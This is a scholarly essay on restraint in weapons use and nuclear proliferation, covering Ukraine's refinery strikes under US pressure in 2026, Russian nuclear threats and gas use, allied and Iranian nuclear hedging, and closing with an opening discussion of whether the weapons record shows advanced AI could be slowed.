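Even with its drones, Ukraine still depended on the United States. In March 2025, after Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office, the United States stopped sending arms and sharing intelligence for about a week, until Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. On the morning of the ceasefire talks, Ukraine launched more than 300 drones at Russia, by the Russian count. It could attack without American help, but it could not easily defend itself or hold the front. American intelligence also made the attacks more effective. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the United States had been helping Ukraine for months to plan strikes on Russian energy sites, the kind of target Austin had asked it to avoid.

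### The refinery pause of October 2026

Washington reversed itself again in 2026. Fuel prices had risen since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February, and Trump faced midterm elections on 3 November. Meduza's *‘Quite a stupid thing’* (2026) reports that in September he called on Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries and linked American diesel shortages to the war in Ukraine. Energy economists mainly blamed the war with Iran. Biden had feared a war with Russia, but Trump was motivated by the price of diesel.

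On Friday 9 October, Trump announced a deal to buy Russian diesel, and the next day he called for Ukraine to replace Zelensky, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Volodymyr Zelensky resumes attacks on Russian refineries after US withdraws intelligence*. On Sunday, Zelensky offered to stop hitting refineries if Russia stopped attacking Ukraine's energy system (Reuters, *Ukraine Will Stop Hitting Refineries if Russia Halts Energy Attacks, Zelensky Says*, 2026). Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" the same day, writing, "Both parties have agreed. Do not break it" (The News International, *Trump announces Ukraine-Russia ‘energy ceasefire’*, 2026).

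Zelensky denied knowing of any agreement but said Ukraine would match whatever Moscow accepted (The National, *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to 'energy ceasefire'*, 2026). He also insisted that any truce cover the power grid. Ukraine had only one refinery, which was badly damaged (Fornusek, *'We have one refinery'*, 2026), so a truce for refineries alone would have protected Russia's fuel supply and left Ukrainian homes exposed as winter approached.

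Ukraine still held off. Zelensky said that by 13 October it had gone two days without striking a refinery, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Holds Off Refinery Attacks for Second Day After Trump Ceasefire Claim* (2026). Russia reported shooting down 604 Ukrainian drones on the second night, and others damaged industrial sites in the southern chemical centre of Nevinnomysk. This was restraint in the full sense, because Ukraine was clearly able to hit refineries and wanted to.

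Russia kept bombing power stations, and by Zelensky's account 600,000 people lost electricity. During the pause, Ukraine also stopped receiving American early warnings of Russian ballistic missiles, and Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite internet service, slowed down across the country. Zelensky said that American officers had threatened to block intelligence unless the strikes on Russian energy sites ended, and that Ukraine was later told the disruption was technical. "It was not a technical problem, it was the will," he told the Financial Times. Trump denied that intelligence sharing had stopped. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the network, wrote that the US government set any limits on Starshield.

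In the same interview, published on Thursday 15 October, Zelensky said, "We're done." That morning Ukrainian drones set fire to a refinery in the Ryazan region. The refinery handles nearly 5 per cent of Russia's refining, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hits Russian refinery as Zelensky says ‘we’re done’* (2026).

The missile warnings were back by 18 October, after Ukraine had resumed its attacks, but the limit on Starlink stayed. Zoria (2026), in *Ballistic missile warnings are back, but the Starlink cap stays, Zelenskyy says*, reports that Ukrainian drones lost their connection above 161 kilometres an hour, which made them too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered drones.

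A second, quieter pause followed in mid-October, when commanders told long-range units to stop attacking refineries once they had completed the missions already under way. The Wall Street Journal revealed the pause on 29 October, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine paused strikes on Russian oil refineries following pressure from Trump* (2026) summarises the report. Yevhen Khmara, the defence minister, had advised Zelensky that the diplomatic situation was too delicate. Zelensky agreed but left the military free to resume. On 20 October Trump's envoy Jared Kushner, joining a meeting in Oslo remotely, asked Zelensky for a 30-day pause as a way to show gratitude. Kushner's request cannot have started the pause, because the units already had their instructions, but Trump had been making the same demand for weeks.

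凤凰网's *暂停打击，泽连斯基被曝同意了！* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Journal's report, adds that Trump called Musk the next day and asked him to restore Ukraine's service. American officials told the Journal that the satellite service and the refinery strikes were unrelated. Normal speeds had returned by 24 October, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption* (2026). On 30 October, four days before the American elections, Ukraine struck the Novokuibyshevsk refinery on the Volga.

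### Dating the pause

Accounts that give the length of the pause as three days, as more than a week and as two weeks are measuring different things.

| What is being counted | Dates in October 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's observance of Trump's "energy ceasefire" | 11 to 14 | About three days |
| The unofficial hold that the Journal reported | About 19 to 30 | About eleven days |
| The gap between reported hits on refineries | 15 to 30 | About two weeks |

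The first row rests on Ukrainian statements. UNITED24 Media's *Zelenskyy Says Ukraine Is Done Holding Back on Russian Oil Refineries* gives Zelensky's figure of three days. Russia disputed it. In *Ukraine Attacks Two Oil Refineries, Shows No Move Toward Energy Ceasefire* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak accused Ukraine of hitting refineries in the Saratov and Ryazan regions on 14 October. The Kremlin said the strikes had never stopped. The Associated Press could not verify either side's version (*Ukraine resumes attacks on Russian oil refineries*, 2026).

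The later pause has better support, because Novak confirmed it. "We had a pause for some time, but today attacks on refineries have resumed," he said on 30 October, according to Xinhua's *Russia says Ukraine strikes its oil refineries, gas-chemical complex* (2026). He had accused Ukraine of breaking the first truce and had no obvious reason to credit it with keeping a second. The two-week figure comes from *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries after pause* (2026), published by the partisan outlet YAC News, but it agrees with the dates in the other reports. During the pause, Ukraine still hit a pumping station on the Druzhba oil pipeline on 20 October, the day of Kushner's request.

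Zelensky told reporters on 27 October that his soldiers were trying to be a bit more careful but had no order to leave refineries alone. Informal restraint suited him because he could deny at home that he had given in and could end it without breaking a promise.

### What American pressure achieved

A patron that wants obedience has to make disobeying worse for its client than obeying. Suppose American warnings and satellite links were worth 5 to Ukraine, on the scale used earlier for weighing gains against losses. If Ukraine had an 80 per cent chance of losing them by striking refineries and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, striking would add 70 per cent of 5, or 3.5, to its expected loss. If it would lose them whatever it did, striking would add nothing. Ukraine was close to that position by 14 October, when it was holding back and the help had failed anyway. In the first pause, Ukraine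 saw the threat carried out but had no sign of the assurance that Gerzhoy thinks must accompany it.

Ukraine had something to regain in the second pause, because its satellite links were still slow when the pause began. It resumed its attacks about six days after the speeds recovered. This timing fits a client that complies for as long as its patron is withholding something, but it does not prove the connection. European governments had also advised Zelensky to wait until after the elections, partly because they worried about his quarrel with Trump and the loss of Starlink. Russian attacks were growing heavier too, and on 29 October a drone killed 15 people at Dnipro's railway station.

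Zelensky had also said he could stop attacking Russian energy sites, even if Russia continued its own strikes, provided that Ukraine received more interceptors for its American-made Patriot air defences. Washington did not meet this condition during the pause. Ukraine's restraint in October was a bargaining move, and a norm against striking refineries seems to have played no part.

American pressure therefore interrupted the campaign twice but did not end it. Ukraine builds the drones itself, so Washington could punish their use only by weakening Ukraine's defences in general. That penalty is harsh, but it angers Ukraine's other allies and is hard to sustain for months. By mid-November Ukraine had hit 11 refineries since the end of the pause, according to YAC News' *Ukraine strikes 11 Russian refineries in 18 days* (2026), and Zelensky, who had good reason to choose a high figure, claimed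 that 55 per cent of Russia's refining capacity was out of action. On 3 December Ukraine's General Staff announced a strike on one of Russia's largest refineries, in Tatarstan, 1,000 kilometres from the front (Rannou, 2026, *Ukraine strikes major Russian oil refinery in Tatarstan, General Staff says*).

### Colby's criticism and the European reply

On 17 November Colby told a meeting of Ukraine's military supporters at NATO headquarters that the deep strikes were neither stopping the Russian advance nor bringing peace closer. He said that attacks on civilian targets such as the Russian online retailer Wildberries had probably hardened Russian opinion and made the Kremlin more willing to escalate. He urged Ukraine to concentrate on the front line and on medium-range strikes against Russian supplies. Austin had given similar advice in 2024, before Trump's quarrel with Zelensky.

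Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, called the criticism "quite a stupid thing" and said the allies should be discussing Russia's daily attacks on Ukrainian power, water and heating. Wes Streeting, his British counterpart, said the strikes had degraded Putin's war machine and saved lives. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Senior Pentagon official criticizes Ukraine over long-range strikes, leaves Ramstein* (2026), which summarises a Telegraph report, says Colby left before the Ukrainian defence minister gave a classified briefing on the strikes' effects. One of the Telegraph's sources found it odd for Americans to object to long-range strikes while carrying them out against Iran.

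The disagreement matters because a country with several backers is harder to control. Streeting brought a £240 million air-defence package to the meeting, including more than 1,000 short-range missiles that work against jet-powered drones. Ukraine's own interceptors could not catch those drones while the Starlink limit was in force, so the British missiles reduced the damage that another American restriction could do. Ukraine had paused because it still depended on the United States for missile warnings, satellite links and Patriot interceptors, which Europe could not replace.

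### Russia's nuclear threats

Russia depended on no country in the way that Ukraine depended on the United States, and it threatened nuclear use from the start. When the invasion began, Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert, although American officials saw little change in them. These threats are a main reason why NATO sent no troops and Biden rationed missiles.

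The most dangerous period came in autumn 2022. Ukraine routed Russian forces in the Kharkiv region in September and then threatened about 30,000 Russian troops near the southern city of Kherson, who had a wide river behind them. On 21 September Putin called up reservists and said he was not bluffing about his willingness to use every available weapon. On 30 September, as he annexed four Ukrainian regions, he said the United States had set a precedent by using atomic bombs on Japan. According to *War*, a 2024 book by the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia faced a catastrophic defeat in Kherson.

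Sullivan warned publicly of "catastrophic consequences" for Russia and said American officials had been more specific in private. Woodward reports that Austin told Sergei Shoigu, the Russian defence minister, in October that nuclear use would make the United States reconsider all the limits on its support for Ukraine. Washington could therefore also use its limits on missiles as leverage, by threatening to lift them without having to threaten a nuclear reply. William Burns, the director of the CIA, repeated the warnings to his Russian counterpart in Turkey in November.

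India and China also objected. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, told Putin in September that this was not an era of war, and India's defence minister told Shoigu in October that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. On 4 November Xi Jinping, meeting the German chancellor in Beijing, called on the world to oppose the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons. The G20 governments, including Russia, declared both inadmissible later that month.

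### Why Russia did not carry them out

Putin said in a speech on 27 October 2022 that a nuclear strike made no political or military sense. This is the baseline explanation, and it has some merit. Ukrainian troops were spread thinly along a front of about 1,000 kilometres and offered few targets worth a warhead, and the American physicists had found the same problem in Vietnam. Fallout might also have reached Russian troops or land that Russia had just annexed. But Putin had spent the previous weeks implying the opposite, so his statement is weak evidence of what he had considered.

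Russia withdrew across the river in good order by 11 November, and the troops whose destruction might have provoked a nuclear strike escaped. Putin accepted the humiliating loss of the only regional capital his army had captured since the invasion, but because his troops could retreat, he did not have to choose between defeat and using nuclear weapons. Burns said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use that autumn. Other observers think Putin was bluffing throughout, and no Russian documents have emerged that could settle the question.

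Fear of the American response is a plausible reason for Putin's restraint, and the American warnings were early, private and specific. The influence of China and India is harder to judge. The patron penalty for a great power is normally zero, but Russia became an exception after 2022, when sanctions closed much of the European market and the two countries came to buy most of its crude oil. Neither is known to have threatened to stop buying. Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, said in January 2025 that he had reason to believe China had told Russia not to use nuclear weapons and that this had helped. Xi's public warning came only days before Russia announced its retreat from Kherson, so any Chinese influence on the decisions of September and October must have been private.

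The Chinese and Indian objections are better evidence about the norm against nuclear use. Both governments abstained when the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion, and kept trading with Russia while its army killed tens of thousands of people by conventional means. Yet they spoke out against a nuclear strike on Ukraine, which was not an ally of either. They may have believed that nuclear use was wrong, or feared that it would set a precedent and spread nuclear weapons across Asia. Either way, they treated it as different in kind from the war they were tolerating. Putin shows little sign of having internalised the norm, since he cited Hiroshima as a precedent, which a leader who found nuclear use unthinkable would probably not do.

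Ukraine's own attacks later tested some of the thresholds in Russia's nuclear doctrine. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents used drones hidden in lorries to destroy or damage long-range bombers at several Russian airbases, one of them in Siberia. Under the doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that undermine its ability to retaliate with them, but it answered with heavier conventional bombing. By November 2026 Ukraine had also brought down a road span of the Crimean Bridge, a symbol of Putin's rule. Russia had less reason to consider nuclear weapons than in autumn 2022 because its conventional position was stronger, but its restraint still shows that it did not treat its published thresholds as automatic.

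### Tear gas and chloropicrin

Russia has regularly used a different forbidden weapon, the tear gas CS. Its troops drop CS grenades from small drones into Ukrainian trenches and dugouts. The gas seldom kills, but it drives soldiers into the open, where artillery and other drones can hit them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Russia and Ukraine have both joined, allows police to use CS but forbids it as a method of warfare.

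In May 2024 the US State Department also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies used in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence services reported in July 2025 that Russian use of chemical agents had become widespread and routine. By then Ukraine had counted about 9,000 attacks. Dutch officials linked at least three deaths directly to the agents and said that more than 2,500 soldiers had reported symptoms.

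The OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, has confirmed part of this. In November 2024 it reported finding the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region, and in February and June 2025 it reported CS in samples from other attacks. Ukraine had requested help analysing samples, and the reports did not name the attacker. The evidence for tear gas is therefore independent, but the evidence for chloropicrin and the scale of its use comes from governments that support Ukraine. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

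Other governments responded with measures that demanded little of them. The convention's members voted Russia off the organisation's executive council in November 2023, before most of these findings, and Britain and the European Union later placed sanctions on the Russian military units and officials responsible. No government launched missiles at Russian bases, as the United States had done at a Syrian air base after Assad's sarin attack in 2017. The agents used in Ukraine killed far fewer people than the sarin, but enforcement of the gas taboo evidently also depends on who breaks it, since Russia could retaliate in a way that Syria could not.

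### Why Ukraine has not replied in kind

Ukraine could retaliate with tear gas. It has a chemical industry and more small drones than almost any other army, and Russian soldiers also shelter in trenches. Inspectors have published no finding that it has done so, although individual units may have used irritants without confirmation.

Fear of retaliation explains little of Ukraine's restraint, because Russia was already using the gas, though Ukraine might still fear something worse, since Russia has shown that it can make nerve agents. Dependence on patrons is a stronger explanation. Ukraine depends on arms and money from governments that condemn chemical weapons, and it is asking those governments to punish Russia for using them. Iran was in a similar position in the 1980s, when it wanted the UN to condemn Iraq. If Ukraine used gas, it would lose that case and gain little, because a drone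 carrying an explosive grenade can usually do more damage than one carrying tear gas.

When Russia attacked Ukraine's power stations, Ukraine attacked Russian refineries and power supplies in return, and kept doing so against the wishes of the United States, its most important patron. It responded differently to Russia's chemical attacks, by collecting samples, prosecuting Russian commanders in their absence and, in December 2024, killing General Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's chemical defence troops, with a bomb in Moscow. Ukraine's leaders were willing to defy Washington and assassinate a general, so caution alone does not explain why they did not use gas.

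The difference may still be in how much Ukraine gains. Burning refineries deprives Russia of money and fuel, while tear gas would win Ukraine a few trenches. A norm against gas may also have restrained Ukraine, but the only evidence would be a commander asking to use gas and a superior refusing because it was wrong. No such exchange is public. People told a newspaper about the refinery order that Zelensky denied giving, and it became known in about two weeks. Any discussion of gas has stayed secret or never took place.

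## Iran and American allies reconsider the bomb, 2022 to 2026

South Korea, Japan, Poland and Germany, unlike Ukraine, have American promises of defence, but since 2022 they have had reasons to doubt them. Russia's nuclear threats made Washington cautious about helping Ukraine, and in February 2024 Trump told a rally that he would encourage Russia to do whatever it wanted to NATO members that didn't spend enough on defence. If American guarantees kept allies from building nuclear weapons, these doubts should revive their interest in them. But the doubts need not lead to weapons programmes, because an ally that builds a bomb may still lose American troops, reactor fuel and trade.

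### South Korea and Japan

Public support for acquiring a bomb is higher in South Korea than in any other American ally. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found 76 per cent support in 2025. The fate of Ukraine probably explains little of this, because the Chicago Council had already found 71 per cent in December 2021, before Russia invaded. North Korea's growing arsenal is a better explanation. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, 60 per cent favoured a bomb, but support fell to about 37 per cent when interviewers mentioned penalties such as sanctions and the loss of the American alliance.

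In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later the United States promised to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning and to send a nuclear-armed submarine to South Korea, and Seoul reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Yoon had won these promises by raising the possibility of a South Korean bomb, without taking any step towards building one.

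His successor, Lee Jae-myung, has rejected a South Korean bomb but wants nuclear-powered submarines armed with conventional weapons. Trump approved the idea in autumn 2025 (AFP, *What we know about S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine plans*, 2025). Formal talks on the submarines and other summit agreements began in June 2026 (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). In November South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the project in 2027 and deploy the first submarine in the late 2030s.

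Seoul still lacks the American reactor fuel for its planned nuclear submarines. It is seeking a separate military agreement to get it, but closer scrutiny by Congress could complicate the talks (Bahk, *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, 2026). The government also plans to write a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons into its submarine law (Anadolu Agency, *South Korea to enshrine nuclear non-proliferation pledge in law*, 2026). The project gives Washington more leverage over South Korea, because a nuclear weapons programme would almost certainly end the fuel supply.

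The United States made a less visible concession that may matter more, agreeing in November 2025 to support a process leading to South Korean uranium enrichment and reprocessing for civil purposes. In the 1970s it had pressed Park Chung-hee to give up a reprocessing plant.

Japan already has both technologies. It keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counts eight kilograms as enough for one bomb. But the Japanese debate is mainly about American weapons. Since 1967 Japan has promised not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had long wanted to revise the last of these principles. At the Nagasaki memorial in August 2026 she avoided promising to keep the principles, according to Zhao's *Takaichi avoids clear commitment to non-nuclear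 principles again at Nagasaki memorial* (2026). In October she told parliament that the government still upheld all three but that their wording in security documents due by the end of the year was open to discussion, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

Xinhua and Zhao's newspaper, the *Global Times*, are Chinese state media with an interest in making Japan look dangerous, but Xinhua's accounts are based on Japanese newspaper reports. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) retells a Mainichi Shimbun report that Takaichi's office encouraged its junior coalition partner to call for a review of the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. One reason was a new American nuclear cruise missile, which submarines visiting Japan could carry after 2032. Allowing such visits would tie Japan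 more closely to the United States. In December 2025 an official in Takaichi's office told reporters that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons, and the government responded by reaffirming its non-nuclear principles.

### A second protector for Europe

European governments have looked to France, which has about 290 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered allies "forward deterrence", under which they could contribute conventional forces to French nuclear operations and France could temporarily base nuclear-capable aircraft on their soil. The French president alone would decide whether to use the weapons.

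Germany has responded most actively. Its chancellor and Macron chair a joint nuclear steering group, and German troops were due to join a French nuclear exercise for the first time in 2026, according to RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing* (2026), by the security analyst Aylin Matlé. Höller (2026) reports in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* that a nuclear-capable French Rafale jet stayed temporarily at the Nörvenich air base near Cologne. Germany still prefers to rely on NATO's arrangement, under which its pilots train to deliver American bombs. It reaffirmed in the 1990 reunification treaty that it would not make or possess nuclear weapons, and only 31 per cent of Germans favoured a national bomb in a March 2025 Forsa poll.

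Polish leaders have spoken more boldly. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should look at opportunities related to nuclear weapons, and a poll around that time found that just over half of Poles favoured their country having its own. Yet Polish governments have mainly sought the protection of other countries' weapons. President Andrzej Duda wanted American warheads on Polish soil, and a French-Polish nuclear group met for the first time in Paris in July 2026 (RBC-Ukraine's *Poland and France launch nuclear umbrella talks* (2026)).

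By October France was working with ten European countries on infrastructure, early warning and intelligence links, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent* (2026). Britain agreed in July 2025 to coordinate its nuclear forces with France's and is rejoining NATO's mission to deliver American bombs.

The French offer supplements American protection and could not easily replace it. *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the Center for Security Studies, a Swiss research institute, concludes that the offer depends on NATO's nuclear guarantee continuing. French voters will also choose Macron's successor in 2027, so an ally that doubts the American president because of American elections has a similar reason to doubt the French one. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) presents his plan as a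 race to build the arrangement before French politics can undo it.

Nobody has produced evidence that any of the four allies is working on a warhead. Doubt about American protection has revived their interest in nuclear weapons, as the patron explanation predicts, but it has mostly led governments to seek more protection from Washington or Paris. Norms may help explain why Germany and Japan went no further, given their publics' reluctance. They explain less in South Korea, where most people say they want the bomb but the government still hesitates. American protection of these allies has weakened more than American leverage over them has, so nobody yet knows what they would do if both were gone.

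### What governments learned from Ukraine

Many people conclude from the war in Ukraine that a country that gives up nuclear weapons may be invaded. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to give up its warheads, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it and that Russia would not have invaded if Ukraine had kept them. In late 2024 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 73 per cent of Ukrainians wanted nuclear weapons again. Only 46 per cent still did if it meant sanctions and the end of Western aid, so pressure from foreign backers influences opinion even in a country under attack.

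Finland and Sweden drew a different lesson. Russia had attacked a neighbour outside NATO but had not invaded a member, so Finland joined the alliance in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Sweden, which had once worked on its own bomb, this time chose a formal guarantee. The war also showed that nuclear threats could limit outside help to a victim, which makes the weapons look useful to an aggressor. This may influence states with no possible protector more than it influences others.

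### Influence without a bomb

A state with neither a patron nor a bomb can still try to benefit from nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly. This strategy is called hedging. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and added that the outcome "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann (2024) uses this speech in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* to introduce three ways nuclear latency might protect a state.

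| Strategy | What the state threatens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | To build a bomb if attacked | The punishment is mild, and the attacker may expect the state to build a bomb anyway |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | To build a bomb during the war and use it | The attacker may win, or destroy the programme, before the bomb is ready |
| Deterrence by doubt | That it may already have a bomb | Suspicion can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent |

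The delay in building a bomb is the main difference between latent and ordinary nuclear deterrence. Suppose an attacker sees a 10 per cent chance that a nuclear-armed state would retaliate, doing 100 units of harm. The expected loss is 10. If the state still has to build its bomb, and the attacker is 80 per cent confident of stopping it, the expected loss falls to 2. An attacker that values destroying the programme at 5 would therefore bomb the latent state but not the armed one. Leaders also tend to discount harm that is years away, which weakens the threat further.

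Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, thought that nuclear latency would invite instability without providing security. Fuhrmann thinks it helps under some conditions and is dangerous under others. One condition is that a latent state must convince its enemies that it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone, which is the kind of assurance that Gerzhoy thinks must accompany a patron's threats.

### Why Iran stopped short

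Iran had no patron to forbid it a bomb or protect it from attack. Its January 2025 partnership treaty with Russia contained no promise of defence. According to American intelligence, Iran halted its secret nuclear weapons project in 2003, but it went on enriching uranium. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one.

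Iranian officials gave a religious reason for not building the bomb. Khamenei spoke against nuclear weapons from 2003, and in 2010 he declared their use forbidden under Islam. The timing is the main reason to doubt that the ruling caused the restraint. The weapons project had operated under Khamenei, and he publicly forbade the bomb only after outsiders had exposed Iran's hidden enrichment plant in 2002. Officials also treated the ruling as conditional. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran would have to change its doctrine if its existence were threatened. He was using the possibility of a bomb as a deterrent, which an internalised norm would rule out.

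Fear of attack better fits the date when Iran stopped its warhead work. American forces invaded neighbouring Iraq in March 2003, citing its supposed weapons programmes, and Iran stopped that autumn. But fear alone can't explain why Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the needs of its power reactors, even though this made an attack more likely.

Sanctions affected how far Iran enriched its uranium. Under heavy economic pressure, Iran agreed in 2015 to strict limits and inspections in return for relief. Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and in 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent and bombs about 90 per cent, but enriching to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach 90. By June 2025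 Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

Iran benefited from latency, the ability to build a bomb without having built one, which explains why it enriched uranium but went no further. It had used the programme to win relief from sanctions in 2015, and a larger stock gave it more to bargain with. Calculation accounts for most of what Iran did. The religious ruling may have strengthened that restraint or made it easier to defend at home, but there is no known case of Iran giving up something it wanted because of the ruling.

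### The attacks and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12 days of attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Israel also killed nuclear scientists. Deterrence by proliferation had failed, apparently because the attackers believed they could cripple the programme before Iran could carry out its threat.

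Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were among the targets (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026)). The attacks killed Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him and is not bound by his religious ruling. In July, Iran's top clerical body endorsed Mojtaba's call for revenge, according to *Iran’s top clerical body endorses Leader’s call for revenge* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

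In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant or whether it held nuclear material. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had said in March that much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025, so the attacks reduced both its ability to enrich uranium and outsiders' ability to see what remains. Whether or not Iran intended it, it is now in the position of deterring attack through doubt about its capabilities, which is risky. Saddam Hussein left it unclear whether he still had banned weapons, partly to frighten Iran, and the United States invaded.

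### The debate in Tehran

Several Iranian politicians now want to leave the NPT, which a member can do with three months' notice. In September 2026 lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Its sponsor argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership had brought Iran nothing but harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, replied that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal. The Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) reports that he thinks Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, because announcing or even debating withdrawal could harm the country. Since he objected to the timing rather than on religious or legal grounds, his position offers little reassurance about the longer term.

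On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of Iran's NPT membership and military doctrine an "unavoidable necessity". The previous week Mohsen Rezaei, head of the National Security Council, had said that Iran had not decided to change its nuclear doctrine (Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty*, 2026). The supreme leader would have the final say. Iran also told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume its obligations once conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

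These statements suit a government that wants to keep its options open and its enemies uncertain. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that the lawmaker Qashqavi called withdrawal a "serious national demand" on 15 November but also discussed Iran's conditions for resuming diplomacy. The American midterm elections seem to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). That gives Iran less reason to hurry, though it might also use a quiet period to work in secret.

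### Whether attacks weaken restraint

An attack on a state that has held back reduces the reward for holding back. Iran lost sanctions relief in 2018 while it was keeping to the agreement, and Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 while American intelligence thought it was not building a weapon. If Iranian leaders now expect attacks whatever they do, the threat of attack gives them little reason to go without a bomb. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites. But it can also devastate Seoul with artillery and has China as a neighbour and ally, so its safety does not depend on the bomb alone.

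The opposite argument is that Iran suffered because it came close to being able to build a bomb. No other state without nuclear weapons was producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and Iran's critics could point to hidden sites and to the breach the IAEA had just found. Germany, Japan and Brazil enrich uranium under inspection, and nobody threatens to bomb them. On this view, other governments are safer with a small, open programme. But Germany and Japan also have a powerful protector, and Brazil has no enemy comparable to Iran's, so their safety is weak evidence that openness would have protected Iran.

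Iraq is the closest precedent. Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret weapons programme. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam ordered a crash programme to produce one by April 1991, as Fuhrmann recounts, but the Gulf War ended it. Iran starts from a stronger position than Iraq did in 1981, because it has trained specialists and probably still holds much of its enriched uranium. But its enemies' intelligence services knew where to find its commanders and scientists, so rushing to build a bomb in secret is more dangerous for Iran than it was for Saddam.

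## What the weapons record predicts about AI, as argued from 2022 to early 2026

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of advanced AI, and in 2022 several of them began to ask whether the history of weapons showed that anyone could slow it down. Matthijs Maas, in his essay for Verfassungsblog, started from the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 argument that the only realistic answer to some new technologies was "relinquishment". Many people who worried about AI thought giving it up was hopeless, because its economic and military advantages seemed too great to resist. Maas replied that governments and inventors had passed up technologies that looked inevitable at the time.

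### Technologies left unbuilt

Besides the abandoned nuclear programmes, Maas lists many stranger cases. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early design for a national computer network. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas counts about 160 candidate cases in all, many of which still need investigation.

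Maas attributes only a few of these cases to concern about risk, treaties or reputation. In others, the sponsors thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, or rival offices blocked it. Some of his attributions are doubtful. He credits treaties with ending American attempts to control the weather during the Vietnam War, but the United States stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, five years before governments signed the treaty against it. Nuclear-powered aircraft, another of his cases, fit the baseline explanation, since they were heavy and dangerous and long-range missiles made them unnecessary.

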